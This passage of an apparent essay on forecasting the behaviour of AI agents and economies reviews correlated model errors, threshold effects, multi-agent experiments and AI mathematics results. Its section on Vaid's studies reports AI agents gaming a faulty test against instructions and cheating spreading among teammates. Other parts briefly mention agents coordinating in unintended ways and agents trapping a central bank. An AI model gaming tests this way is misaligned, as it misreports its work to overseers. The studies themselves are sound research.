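The higher value is realistic for copies of at least one small model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet against one another on questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. A market of ten copies got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than the 70.2% that one copy scored alone, and raising the number of copies from 5 to 40 made no difference. Between models from different families, the correlation fell to 0.40, which would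 make ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. Training causes part of the correlation. In one pair of otherwise matching models, training to give the answers people prefer raised it from 0.56 to 0.80.

Buying AI models from several suppliers may not do much to prevent shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which would affect these figures.

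*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) explains that two models that both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong will show correlations like these even if nothing else connects them. The formula holds whatever the source of the correlation, so a crowd that fails together on hard questions is still unreliable. But people fail together on hard questions too, so to show that replacing people with AI agents makes a market more fragile, researchers would need to compare the two on the same questions.

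Shared judgment is also an advantage when it is right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then showed every agent the same set of comments, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With these comments, each additional AI agent increased the pricing error, which reached five to seven times the baseline when all the traders were AI agents. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so some of the error came from agents following instructions. Even so, traders who had read different news would not all have been wrong in the same direction.

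Ross and colleagues also asked seven models how they would trade in 64 situations, and removed the part of each answer that responded to mispricing. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Seven models give only 21 pairs, so this is an early result. If it holds up, the correlation could grow as models improve. Better models may also make smaller errors, however, and the risk depends on both the size of the errors and how correlated they are.

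### When people and agents respond to the forecast

In the 1970s, economists used equations estimated from past data to predict what a new policy would do. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) argued that these predictions could in principle give no useful information about a policy's effects, because the numbers in the equations summarize decisions people made under the old policy, and a new policy gives people reason to decide differently. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

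Suppose, for example, that a government has paid occasional bonuses, and households have spent 20 cents of each extra dollar and saved the rest. That figure accurately described how households treated the bonuses, but an economist who uses it to predict the effect of a permanent annual payment will greatly underestimate spending, because people spend much more of an income they expect to keep.

Lucas praised the short-term forecasting record of the big economic models. He explained that forecasters kept adjusting their equations to fit recent errors, and the adjustments could keep up because people usually change their habits slowly. They might not keep up with AI agents. A company can give new instructions to all its agents overnight, and agents that read a tax rule on the morning it appears could be acting on it by noon. Last quarter's data would then be a poor guide even to next month.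 This is an inference from Lucas's argument, and it depends on how much freedom companies give their agents.

A forecast can change events even without a new policy. If savers believe a prediction that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. If producers believe a prediction of a shortage, they may make more and prevent it. In February 2026, Citrini Research published a fictional account of an AI-driven economic crisis in 2028, and the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) reported that it "rocked the stock market". Anyone forecasting share prices that week needed to account for the story's effect, even though the fall in prices was not evidence that the crisis would happen.

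Institutions can also mislead each other without anyone publishing a prediction. *The Natural Rate of Interest Through a Hall of Mirrors* (Rungcharoenkitkul and Winkler, 2022) models a central bank and a private sector that are both trying to estimate the economy's natural interest rate. Each looks for clues in the economy's behavior, but that behavior partly reflects what the other believes. The resulting feedback is one possible explanation for why interest rates stayed low for so long.

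A forecaster can often allow for people's responses to the forecast. Suppose a city announces each morning what share of drivers will use a bridge. Drivers differ in how much traffic they will tolerate, with limits spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and each avoids the bridge if the forecast is above their limit. If the city announces 80%, only 20% of drivers use the bridge, and if it announces 30%, 70% do. If it announces 50%, half of them do, so the forecast is correct.

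Now suppose that copies of one navigation agent choose every driver's route, and they all avoid the bridge when the forecast is above 50%. Every car takes the bridge if the city publishes a forecast of 50% or less, and none do if it publishes a higher one, so any forecast it publishes will be wrong. An accurate public forecast was possible before because drivers had different limits, but the copies all have the same one.

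### Agents that predict people better than people predict them

At the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers in August 2026, the economist Markus Brunnermeier described a problem he calls asymmetric understanding, in which one side can predict the other's responses much more reliably than the other can predict theirs (*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, 2026). An AI agent has learned how people think from a vast body of human writing, while people may be unable to translate the agent's way of deciding into any concepts they have. This differs from asymmetric information, which economists have long studied, as when the seller of a used car knows about a fault and the buyer does not. The buyer still knows what a fault is and can guess how a dishonest seller would behave.

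AI agents might make a central bank's job harder in two ways. Officials read market prices for clues about what traders know. If bond prices fall after an announcement, officials can infer what worried traders because they have a fair idea of what traders want. If the traders are agents with unfamiliar aims, the same fall could have many explanations. Agents might also work out how the central bank responds to trouble. Brunnermeier's slides describe agents that set traps to make the central bank pay for the largest possible rescue. The bank couldn't recognize such a trap in advance and would have to choose the policy that does the least harm in the worst case.

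This would also undermine the usual answer to the Lucas critique, in which economists try to model what people want and then work out how they would respond to a new policy. That approach fails if nobody can say what the new participants want.

Brunnermeier presents all this as speculative, and he expects AI's benefits in finance to outweigh the risks. His paper describes a possibility without estimating how likely it is. The reporter Ann Saphir noted that the paper was heavy on philosophy and had few of the equations usual at Jackson Hole.

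The economist Raghuram Rajan (2026) raised several doubts in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*. Central banks will have AI too, so the contest may be between people with AI on both sides. People's behavior is also hard to explain, and they don't always do what their employers want, which finance handles by demanding collateral, limiting borrowing and supervising. Rajan's first point seems the most damaging. A central bank could show a draft announcement to the same models that traders use and watch what they do, which would let it predict the agents without understanding them. This method would work less well if traders gave their agents secret instructions or private data, as they surely would.

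An AI trader would also need to predict all the other AI traders, and Brunnermeier's argument gives no reason to think that would be easy. The larger gap may be between those with the best agents and everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users.

Rajan suggested that correlated behavior might be the greatest danger, and tested for it by asking three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly. They produced three quite different verses, but agents that choose different words could still sell the same shares on the same day.

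### When unpredictable parts have predictable totals

An insurer with a million customers, each with a 1% chance of dying this year, can't predict which of them will die. It can still expect about 10,000 deaths, and the actual number will usually be within 200 of that. Much of economic forecasting works this way. The combined behavior of a million AI agents could be just as steady, even if each agent is hard to predict. Some totals also have firm limits, since the installed compute restricts how many agents can run.

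The insurer's forecast works because the 1% is stable, no one death makes much difference to the total, and the deaths are almost independent. In a large group, even a slight departure from independence can make the total much harder to forecast. If the correlation between any two deaths were 0.001, far too small to notice by comparing pairs of customers, the standard deviation of the total would rise from about 100 deaths to about 3,100. An epidemic can produce this kind of correlation, and a faulty update to a model that all the agents use could do the same among AI agents. The correlations in the experiments on language models are hundreds of times larger than 0.001.

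Thresholds violate a different condition, because one person's choice can decide what 99 others do. This matters only as far as people can see or affect one another. Granovetter calculates what happens if crowds of 100 form at random from a population whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99. About 37% of the crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. Another 14% have exactly one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1, so that person riots alone. Nobody can tell which crowds these will be, but across 1,000 separate crowds, a forecaster can expect about 510, give or take 30, to have at most one rioter. If all the crowds can watch one another, they become a single crowd with a single outcome, so the forecaster can no longer average across crowds.

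*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) similarly proposes that closer links between agents' trades should make herding more likely, and that greater variety in their models and data should make prices more informative. It leaves both propositions for others to test.

A little randomness can restore predictability even within one crowd. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced Granovetter's exact thresholds with probabilities, so that people sometimes join too early or wait too long. An average error rate of about 3% removed most of the unpredictability, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. When a riot is about to stall because nobody has a threshold of 1, someone else joins by chance and the riot continues. Since no person or firm follows an exact threshold, Granovetter's example probably exaggerates how much the outcome depends on one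 individual.

The randomness has to differ between individuals, however, and developers can make copies behave almost identically or make them vary more. When Begin and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation between copies fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy hardly changed. If the copies in the bridge example chose their routes partly at random, an accurate forecast would be possible again.

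Randomness can also start a cascade in a group that has no instigator. Macy and Evtushenko suggest this may explain surprises such as the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union. A forecaster might correctly judge that such a change is coming but have little idea when, because that depends on when enough people happen to act at once.

The overall economy is the sum of many industries, so an industry with 1% of all workers could lose every job and add only about one percentage point to unemployment. Suppose there are 100 such industries, and each has a 5% chance of suddenly switching to AI in a given year. If they switch independently, about five will do so each year, with a standard deviation of about two. National employment would then decline steadily, and the trend would be easy to extrapolate.

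If the correlation between industries is 0.3, perhaps because the same new model reaches all of them at once, the average is still five a year but the standard deviation is about 12. Because the number can't fall below zero, there must be many quiet years and a few in which dozens of industries tip together. In the beta-binomial model, a standard way to represent such correlation, no industry tips in about six years out of ten, compared with fewer than one in 100 if industries were independent. The average risk to each industry would be 5% throughout, so calm national statistics would be weak evidence that the following year will be calm.

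## Experiments on groups of AI agents

Developers usually test AI agents one at a time, but experiments suggest that how an agent behaves alone is often a poor guide to how a group will behave. A forecaster who studies one copy and scales up the result may therefore be wrong. In simple settings, though, researchers have predicted group behavior well by testing how one agent responds to what others have done.

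### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, in which agents cheat by exploiting flaws in how their work is graded. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade special treatment of the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could still pass by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

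When agents running gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and labeled it accepted or rejected. Of the agents that had an accepted cheat in their file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file held only honest work.

Teammates caused only part of the rise. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Testing lone agents with the real instructions would therefore have revealed much of the risk.

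Models differed widely in how they reacted to accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Vaid, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere.

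Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and that the code itself shows them how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. Both probably matter, since agents copied the same cheat more often when it carried the label but still copied it without one. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. With one unlabeled cheat in the file, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Once the file listed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

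To test larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbors, and the code was unlabeled. One planted agent cheated in every round. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A forecast based on only one of these two problems would have been badly wrong about the other.

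### Predicting a group from one agent's responses

A group can also develop a preference that its members don't appear to have. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. At each step, two copies met at random and each picked a name from a list. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see only its own last five meetings, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the groups settled on a shared name within about 15 rounds.

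When the list had only two names, Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with no history chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, too close to half to count as a bias. The groups still favored M, and the imbalance appeared at the third meeting. Copies that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while copies that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Every copy had this tendency from the start, but a tester could find it only by showing a copy the kind of history that arises in a group.

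Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the same idea to simulate groups too large to run directly. They measured how likely a model was to pick each of two words after every possible history, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. The simulations agreed closely with groups of actual models. A lone agent's first choice was a poor guide to what a group would settle on. Given the pair "her" and "his", four models had nearly identical tendencies when tested individually, but in groups, two of the models settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

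Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every run ended with the same word. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. A trial with 20 agents could therefore make an outcome look random when it would be certain with 20,000.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, reduced an agent's response to a short formula. They showed an agent the current opinions of all the others, asked it to choose between opinions A and B, and repeated this with one randomly chosen agent after another. The chance that an agent picks A is

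P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

- m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 (everyone supports B) to 1 (everyone supports A).
- β (beta) is the strength of the agent's tendency to follow the majority.
- h is its own bias, which is positive if it prefers A.
- tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

The formula fitted almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and it implies a threshold effect. When β is 2, agents in an evenly split group pick A 69% of the time if their h is 0.2 and 77% of the time if it is 0.3. But if 90% of a group supports B at the start, a group with an h of 0.2 will stay at about 94% B for a long time, while a group with an h of 0.3 will move over to A.

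De Marzo and colleagues tested this by starting groups with 95% of members on the side they would not normally favor. The formula correctly distinguished the groups that stayed stuck from those that recovered. In another test, 35 agents that never changed position joined 50 ordinary ones and permanently shifted the group, even after the 35 left. De Marzo and colleagues describe the number of such agents needed as small, but 35 is large relative to a group of 50. On a different question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect on a group of 50.

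These predictions work because the agents have only two options and the researchers control everything the agents see. More complex tasks produce failures that nobody has a formula for. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents shared a system with limited capacity for running jobs. Each agent was pursuing a reasonable goal, but they wrote programs that retried up to 30 times a second, and together they made the system almost useless. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

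In another of Anthropic's experiments, each agent in a group of four held part of the evidence for a decision, such as whom to hire. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. For most models, a majority of the group chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, because the group relied on the facts that all its agents already knew. Groups running Mythos 5, one of the newest models in the test, reached about 85%. Such failures are hard to catch by checking each agent's first answer. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed group runs and found that many failures arose only after agents had seen one another's answers.

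### When a team outperforms one agent

The best-known comparisons of team and individual performance date from 2025 and early 2026 and tested models that have since been replaced. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs in 260 combinations of model, design and type of task, all with the same maximum number of steps. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1% against 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. The team's members could search different sources at the same time. In planning tasks set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every team design did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object, while a team spent much of its effort dividing up those few steps.

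Kim and colleagues also report that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, a figure that Imas and colleagues repeat. This figure is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents generated. The failure rate on tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explained just 37% of the variation in performance, but it identified the best design in 87% of cases not used to build it. Forecasters may therefore be able to predict which team design will perform best without being able to predict how well it will perform.

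In another much-cited result, which Imas and colleagues attribute to a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), the study covered seven popular systems and more than 200 tasks. About 42% of the failures came from poor instructions or system design, and about 37% from breakdowns between agents. The failure rates alone don't show that teamwork was the problem, since a single agent might have failed at many of the same tasks.

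Teams of agents usually use more compute than a single agent, so Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five team designs the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model generates while it reasons. They then asked questions that take several steps to answer. Except at the smallest budget, the single agent came first or was statistically tied for first. Tran and Kiela explain that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the material its sender wrote it from, so a handover can lose information but not add any. This argument favors a single agent only if that agent makes perfect use of everything it has read, which models often fail to do with long texts. Teams did better when the researchers heavily corrupted the text, according to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming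 up AI agents is worth the compute*. The argument also doesn't apply to agents that collect different facts.

Newer studies confirm that a fair comparison can reverse the result. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalyzed nine studies and found that teams scored about 4 percentage points lower on average than a single model that could make several attempts or use a similar budget. In one of the nine, debate made a group of five agents less accurate. A majority vote on their answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% after it. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, so debate seemed to help when compared only with that.

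Other recent results favor teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate beat voting by 1.3 points at equal compute on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found debate 1.5 points behind on the same test. Differences this small may depend on the model and the setup. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) reports a larger gap. Its teams learned from earlier collaborations how to organize themselves, and they solved 66.7% of mathematics and physics problems, compared with 58.7% for their strongest member using the same compute. Teams gained most on problems where they could recognize correct reasoning once a member had produced it.

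Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, combined teamwork with repeated attempts by having separate teams of agents work on the same task. They gave copies of a small model 12 hours on each of 12 difficult technical tasks and kept only the best result. Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On a task of writing a mathematical proof in a form a computer can check, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best independent agent scored 19.0.

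They explain the advantage with a formula for the expected best score from n attempts:

best score = μ + σ × a(n)

Here μ is the average score of one attempt, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and a(n) grows slowly with the number of attempts n, from about 1.54 for 10 attempts to 2.51 for 100. In one machine-learning task, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 agents should score about 81.7. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92.1. The formula predicts a 13% advantage for teams, and the measured advantage was 17%. It correctly predicted whether teams or single agents would score higher in nine of the 12 tasks.

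A few runs of one small team can therefore predict roughly what many such teams will achieve. But Wang and colleagues had to run the team to learn its average, because the expected best score of ten independent agents, 69.1, was well below it. They also could not extrapolate from small teams to large ones. On all four tasks where they tested a single team of 100, it did worse than a single team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. They ran each of the larger team sizes only one to five times, and the message board in those teams listed only the newest and unread posts, so better software might help large teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found that a small team was efficient for building software applications, with token use per agent lowest at about eight agents.

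Advice about team design doesn't transfer well between tasks. Putting one agent in charge gave Kim and colleagues their best result in finance, but teams organized this way did worse than independent agents on all three tasks where Wang and colleagues report the comparison. Their method also needs a program that can score every attempt, which businesses don't have for most decisions.

Results also go out of date as models improve. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would stop assigning fixed roles to agents and train models to coordinate instead. A year later, Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together over 12 hours. Two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, failed to combine most of their code changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview combined most of theirs, but mainly by keeping to separate files.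 Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and combined the work. Every group still produced a bad game, including those that coordinated better.

### Simulated societies as a forecasting tool

Researchers can also use language-model agents to stand in for people, and then try out a new policy or a sudden shock on the simulated population. A simple version works like this:

1. The researcher chooses a model and may give each agent a description, such as an age, a job and a set of opinions.
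2. The researcher sets rules for which agents meet and what each can see.
3. A program gives an agent its past experiences as text and asks it to choose an action.
4. The program records what happened, adds it to the memories of the agents involved, and moves on to the next meeting.
5. The researcher repeats the whole simulation many times to see how much the outcome varies.

Large simulations take little compute if the researcher measures the model's choices in advance, as Flint and colleagues did. When an agent has two options and remembers its last five meetings, there are only 1,365 possible histories to measure, including the shorter ones at the start. An agent that can write emails and search the web has too many possible histories to measure in advance, so the researcher must run the model for every decision.

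The naming game has also been played by people, so the AI results can be compared with theirs. In a laboratory experiment with human players, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn an established name. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test on groups of AI agents and found that the necessary share was as low as 2% with one model and as high as 67% with another. The AI groups reproduced the general pattern, in which conventions form and committed minorities can change them, but not the size of the minority required. A forecaster who used AI groups to estimate how many early adopters would change a human custom could have been wrong by a factor of ten. Flint Ashery and colleagues were not trying to simulate people, and they warn that anyone who does should take extra care because of differences like these. The 25% figure is itself uncertain outside the laboratory, where they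 cite estimates from 0.3% to 40%.

Because the results ranged from 2% to 67%, a researcher who tried enough models and instructions could probably find a combination that matched the human figure of 25% exactly. That match would be a result of the search, and the same combination could fail on the next question. The model's training data may also have included accounts of the past event. The model could then reproduce the outcome of a famous bank run without capturing why people withdrew their money.

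New conditions make the problem worse, for much the same reason that Lucas distrusted equations estimated under old policies. Models learn mostly from text about people who did their own shopping and negotiating, with little about how people behave once AI agents do these things for them. Copies of a model may also be too alike to represent a varied public. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. A simulated public with too little variety could change its mind all at once where real people would do so gradually.

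A better test would fix the model and instructions beforehand and use events from after the model's training data ends. Success would still mainly be evidence that the method works for similar events. Simulations are more trustworthy for predicting the behavior of AI agents, because the researcher can use the same models that companies use, at least until the companies switch to newer ones.

### What laboratory groups leave out

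Most of these experiments use copies of one model working for one owner under fixed rules. In an open economy, people and companies choose different models, give them private instructions and replace agents that lose money. Anthropic therefore expects agents to behave in more varied ways outside the laboratory, which would make them less likely to all fail at once. But this variety would not protect them completely. Hu and colleagues found that agents built on small open models could induce cheating in stronger models from other developers.

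Experiments with identical copies also can't show what happens when some people have better agents than others. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) gives the example of a week-long market in which Claude agents traded belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with a stronger model negotiating and $38 with a weaker one. Employees with weaker agents did worse on average but didn't notice. If the same is true of customers, complaints will be a poor warning sign of such losses. Baronchelli also points out that agents with different owners can settle on prices and standard terms that no owner chose.

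Experiments can measure how far a behavior spreads once it has started, but a forecaster also needs to know how often it starts. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and did not establish how often one would arise among agents at work. The networks also ran for only five rounds, with no customers to complain and no managers to change the agents' instructions. In a real company, those people might stop the cheating within a day, or they might miss it because they see only that the tests passed.

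## What has happened where many AI agents are already at work

Outside the laboratory, AI agents have had very uneven effects. In 2026 they solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics within a few months, and they helped more than double the number of software flaws recorded in a year. Meanwhile, US unemployment and productivity growth have been unremarkable.

### Mathematics from May to November 2026

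In May, during an evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In August, the company published ten more results on long-standing open problems, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

A much bigger result followed on September 8. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. It was one of six Millennium Prize Problems still open, each worth $1 million, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI's agents proved that it can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*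 (2026) describes the work:

1. On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard rumors that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems, and asked separate groups to prove and to disprove the Navier–Stokes statement.
2. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier problems, a similar question about fluids without viscosity, known as the Euler equations.
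3. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once.
4. During the run, OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version of the model. It also used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
5. The agents finished on September 5, 88 hours after the first ones started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

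The rumor that someone had solved the Navier–Stokes problem helped bring about a solution, but it was exaggerated. OpenAI later learned that it concerned Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had solved a version of the Euler problem but not Navier–Stokes.

The 88 hours also leave out much human work. Buckmaster had spent about a year on an approach devised by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, in which an outside force drives the fluid. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until August 15. OpenAI's proof also uses an outside force. A dispute over credit followed, which Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) links to the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers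 or agents saw the pair's work, but it cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

Even close observers had little warning. On September 3, two days before the agents finished, the mathematician Terence Tao described a mostly AI-generated solution as "increasingly realistic" in a Mastodon post (Tao 2026).

On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results at once, by computer scientist Scott Aaronson's count in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward that proof for as long as he had known her. Some of the suddenness came from how OpenAI published. The Unique Games paper is dated September 23, so the company had it for about two weeks before releasing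 it.

The pace continued in November. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists three results that had appeared by November 20. Two showed that the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. The third was a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which has deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. An internal Anthropic model wrote the proof in 17.4 million lines of Lean. The evening before, someone at a dinner had asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away, and he had warned against being sure of such things (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

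On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. The next day, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger, is exactly 9/4.

Experts misjudged the answers as well as the dates. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. He had doubted this, but had expected that proving any value above 2 would be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP. His confidence in P ≠ NP changed much less. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), he says he lowered it from 97% to 95% when AI refuted a related hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

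### How much the number of agents mattered

These results may owe little to the number of agents. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to single agents that have become better at long tasks, Imas and colleagues report. This is one insider's judgment, and Brown gave it on September 17, before the October and November results.

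OpenAI's figures give it some support. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes a company statement that the tokens needed to find the ten August solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total. That is about $200 per problem, which is too little to pay for many agents working for days, though the figure may leave out failed attempts. Axios reports that OpenAI put the cost of Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", at least 10,000 times the cost of each August solution.

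Even on Navier–Stokes, the agents seem to have done most of their work separately. They produced about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. But a short message can be very valuable, and the successful group had received ideas from the others.

To separate these effects, OpenAI would need to run the same model on the same problem with 100 agents, with 10,000 that cannot communicate, and with 10,000 that can. Its account includes no such comparison, and the model changed partway through the run, which makes the result even harder to interpret. We can learn little from comparing the 100 agents on Euler with the 10,000 on Navier–Stokes, because Navier–Stokes is the harder problem and the 10,000 agents started with the Euler solution.

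Brown's figure also covers only coordination. Many agents can help without communicating, because only one has to succeed. If each agent had a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a proof, and their chances were independent, 10,000 agents would have an 86% chance of finding at least one. The chance would be lower if the agents were copies that all got stuck in the same place. The number of agents could therefore explain more than 10% of the progress even if Brown is right about coordination.

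The share may also change. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* that teamwork can add less as models improve. But Epoch AI gives a reason to expect more teamwork. An agent that does five separate subtasks in a row still has the text of the first four in its working memory when it reaches the fifth, which is wasteful. Five agents working in parallel avoid this, though customers might still choose a single agent because it costs less. Developers also don't fully control how agents coordinate. Imas and colleagues mention a July 2026 evaluation in which agents acted together in ways their developer had not intended.

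If Brown is roughly right, forecasters could have learned more about mathematics in 2026 from what one agent could do alone than from how many copies a company could run.

### How mathematicians work now

Tao's plans for a public lecture at Caltech show how quickly the field changed. More than a year before he gave it, he agreed to speak in May 2026 on "Machine Assisted Proof". The lecture moved to October, and by then he had changed it so much that it needed a new title (Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*).

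The slides for *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) explain that mathematics had been largely stable for almost a century and had built its institutions on the assumption that proofs are scarce. Now people with enough compute and access to the best models can solve many open problems quickly, often without special expertise. Tao adds that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive amounts of compute have been spent on them.

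Habits changed within months. In late November, Yupan Liu posted an AI-assisted proof about quantum computing that Aaronson thinks would have been one of the top results of 2025 in its field. Yet Aaronson had to remind himself that it had happened, and the use of AI surprised no one. AI companies were uploading major proofs without issuing press releases. Aaronson had also started to assume that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic was correct unless he learned otherwise.

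More of the human work is now understanding proofs that AI has found. When Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, they credited AI with the main ideas and described their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying them. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture impossible to read without AI help. She asked Astra to state two of the proof's central claims clearly, and it assembled the statements from pieces scattered across the paper.

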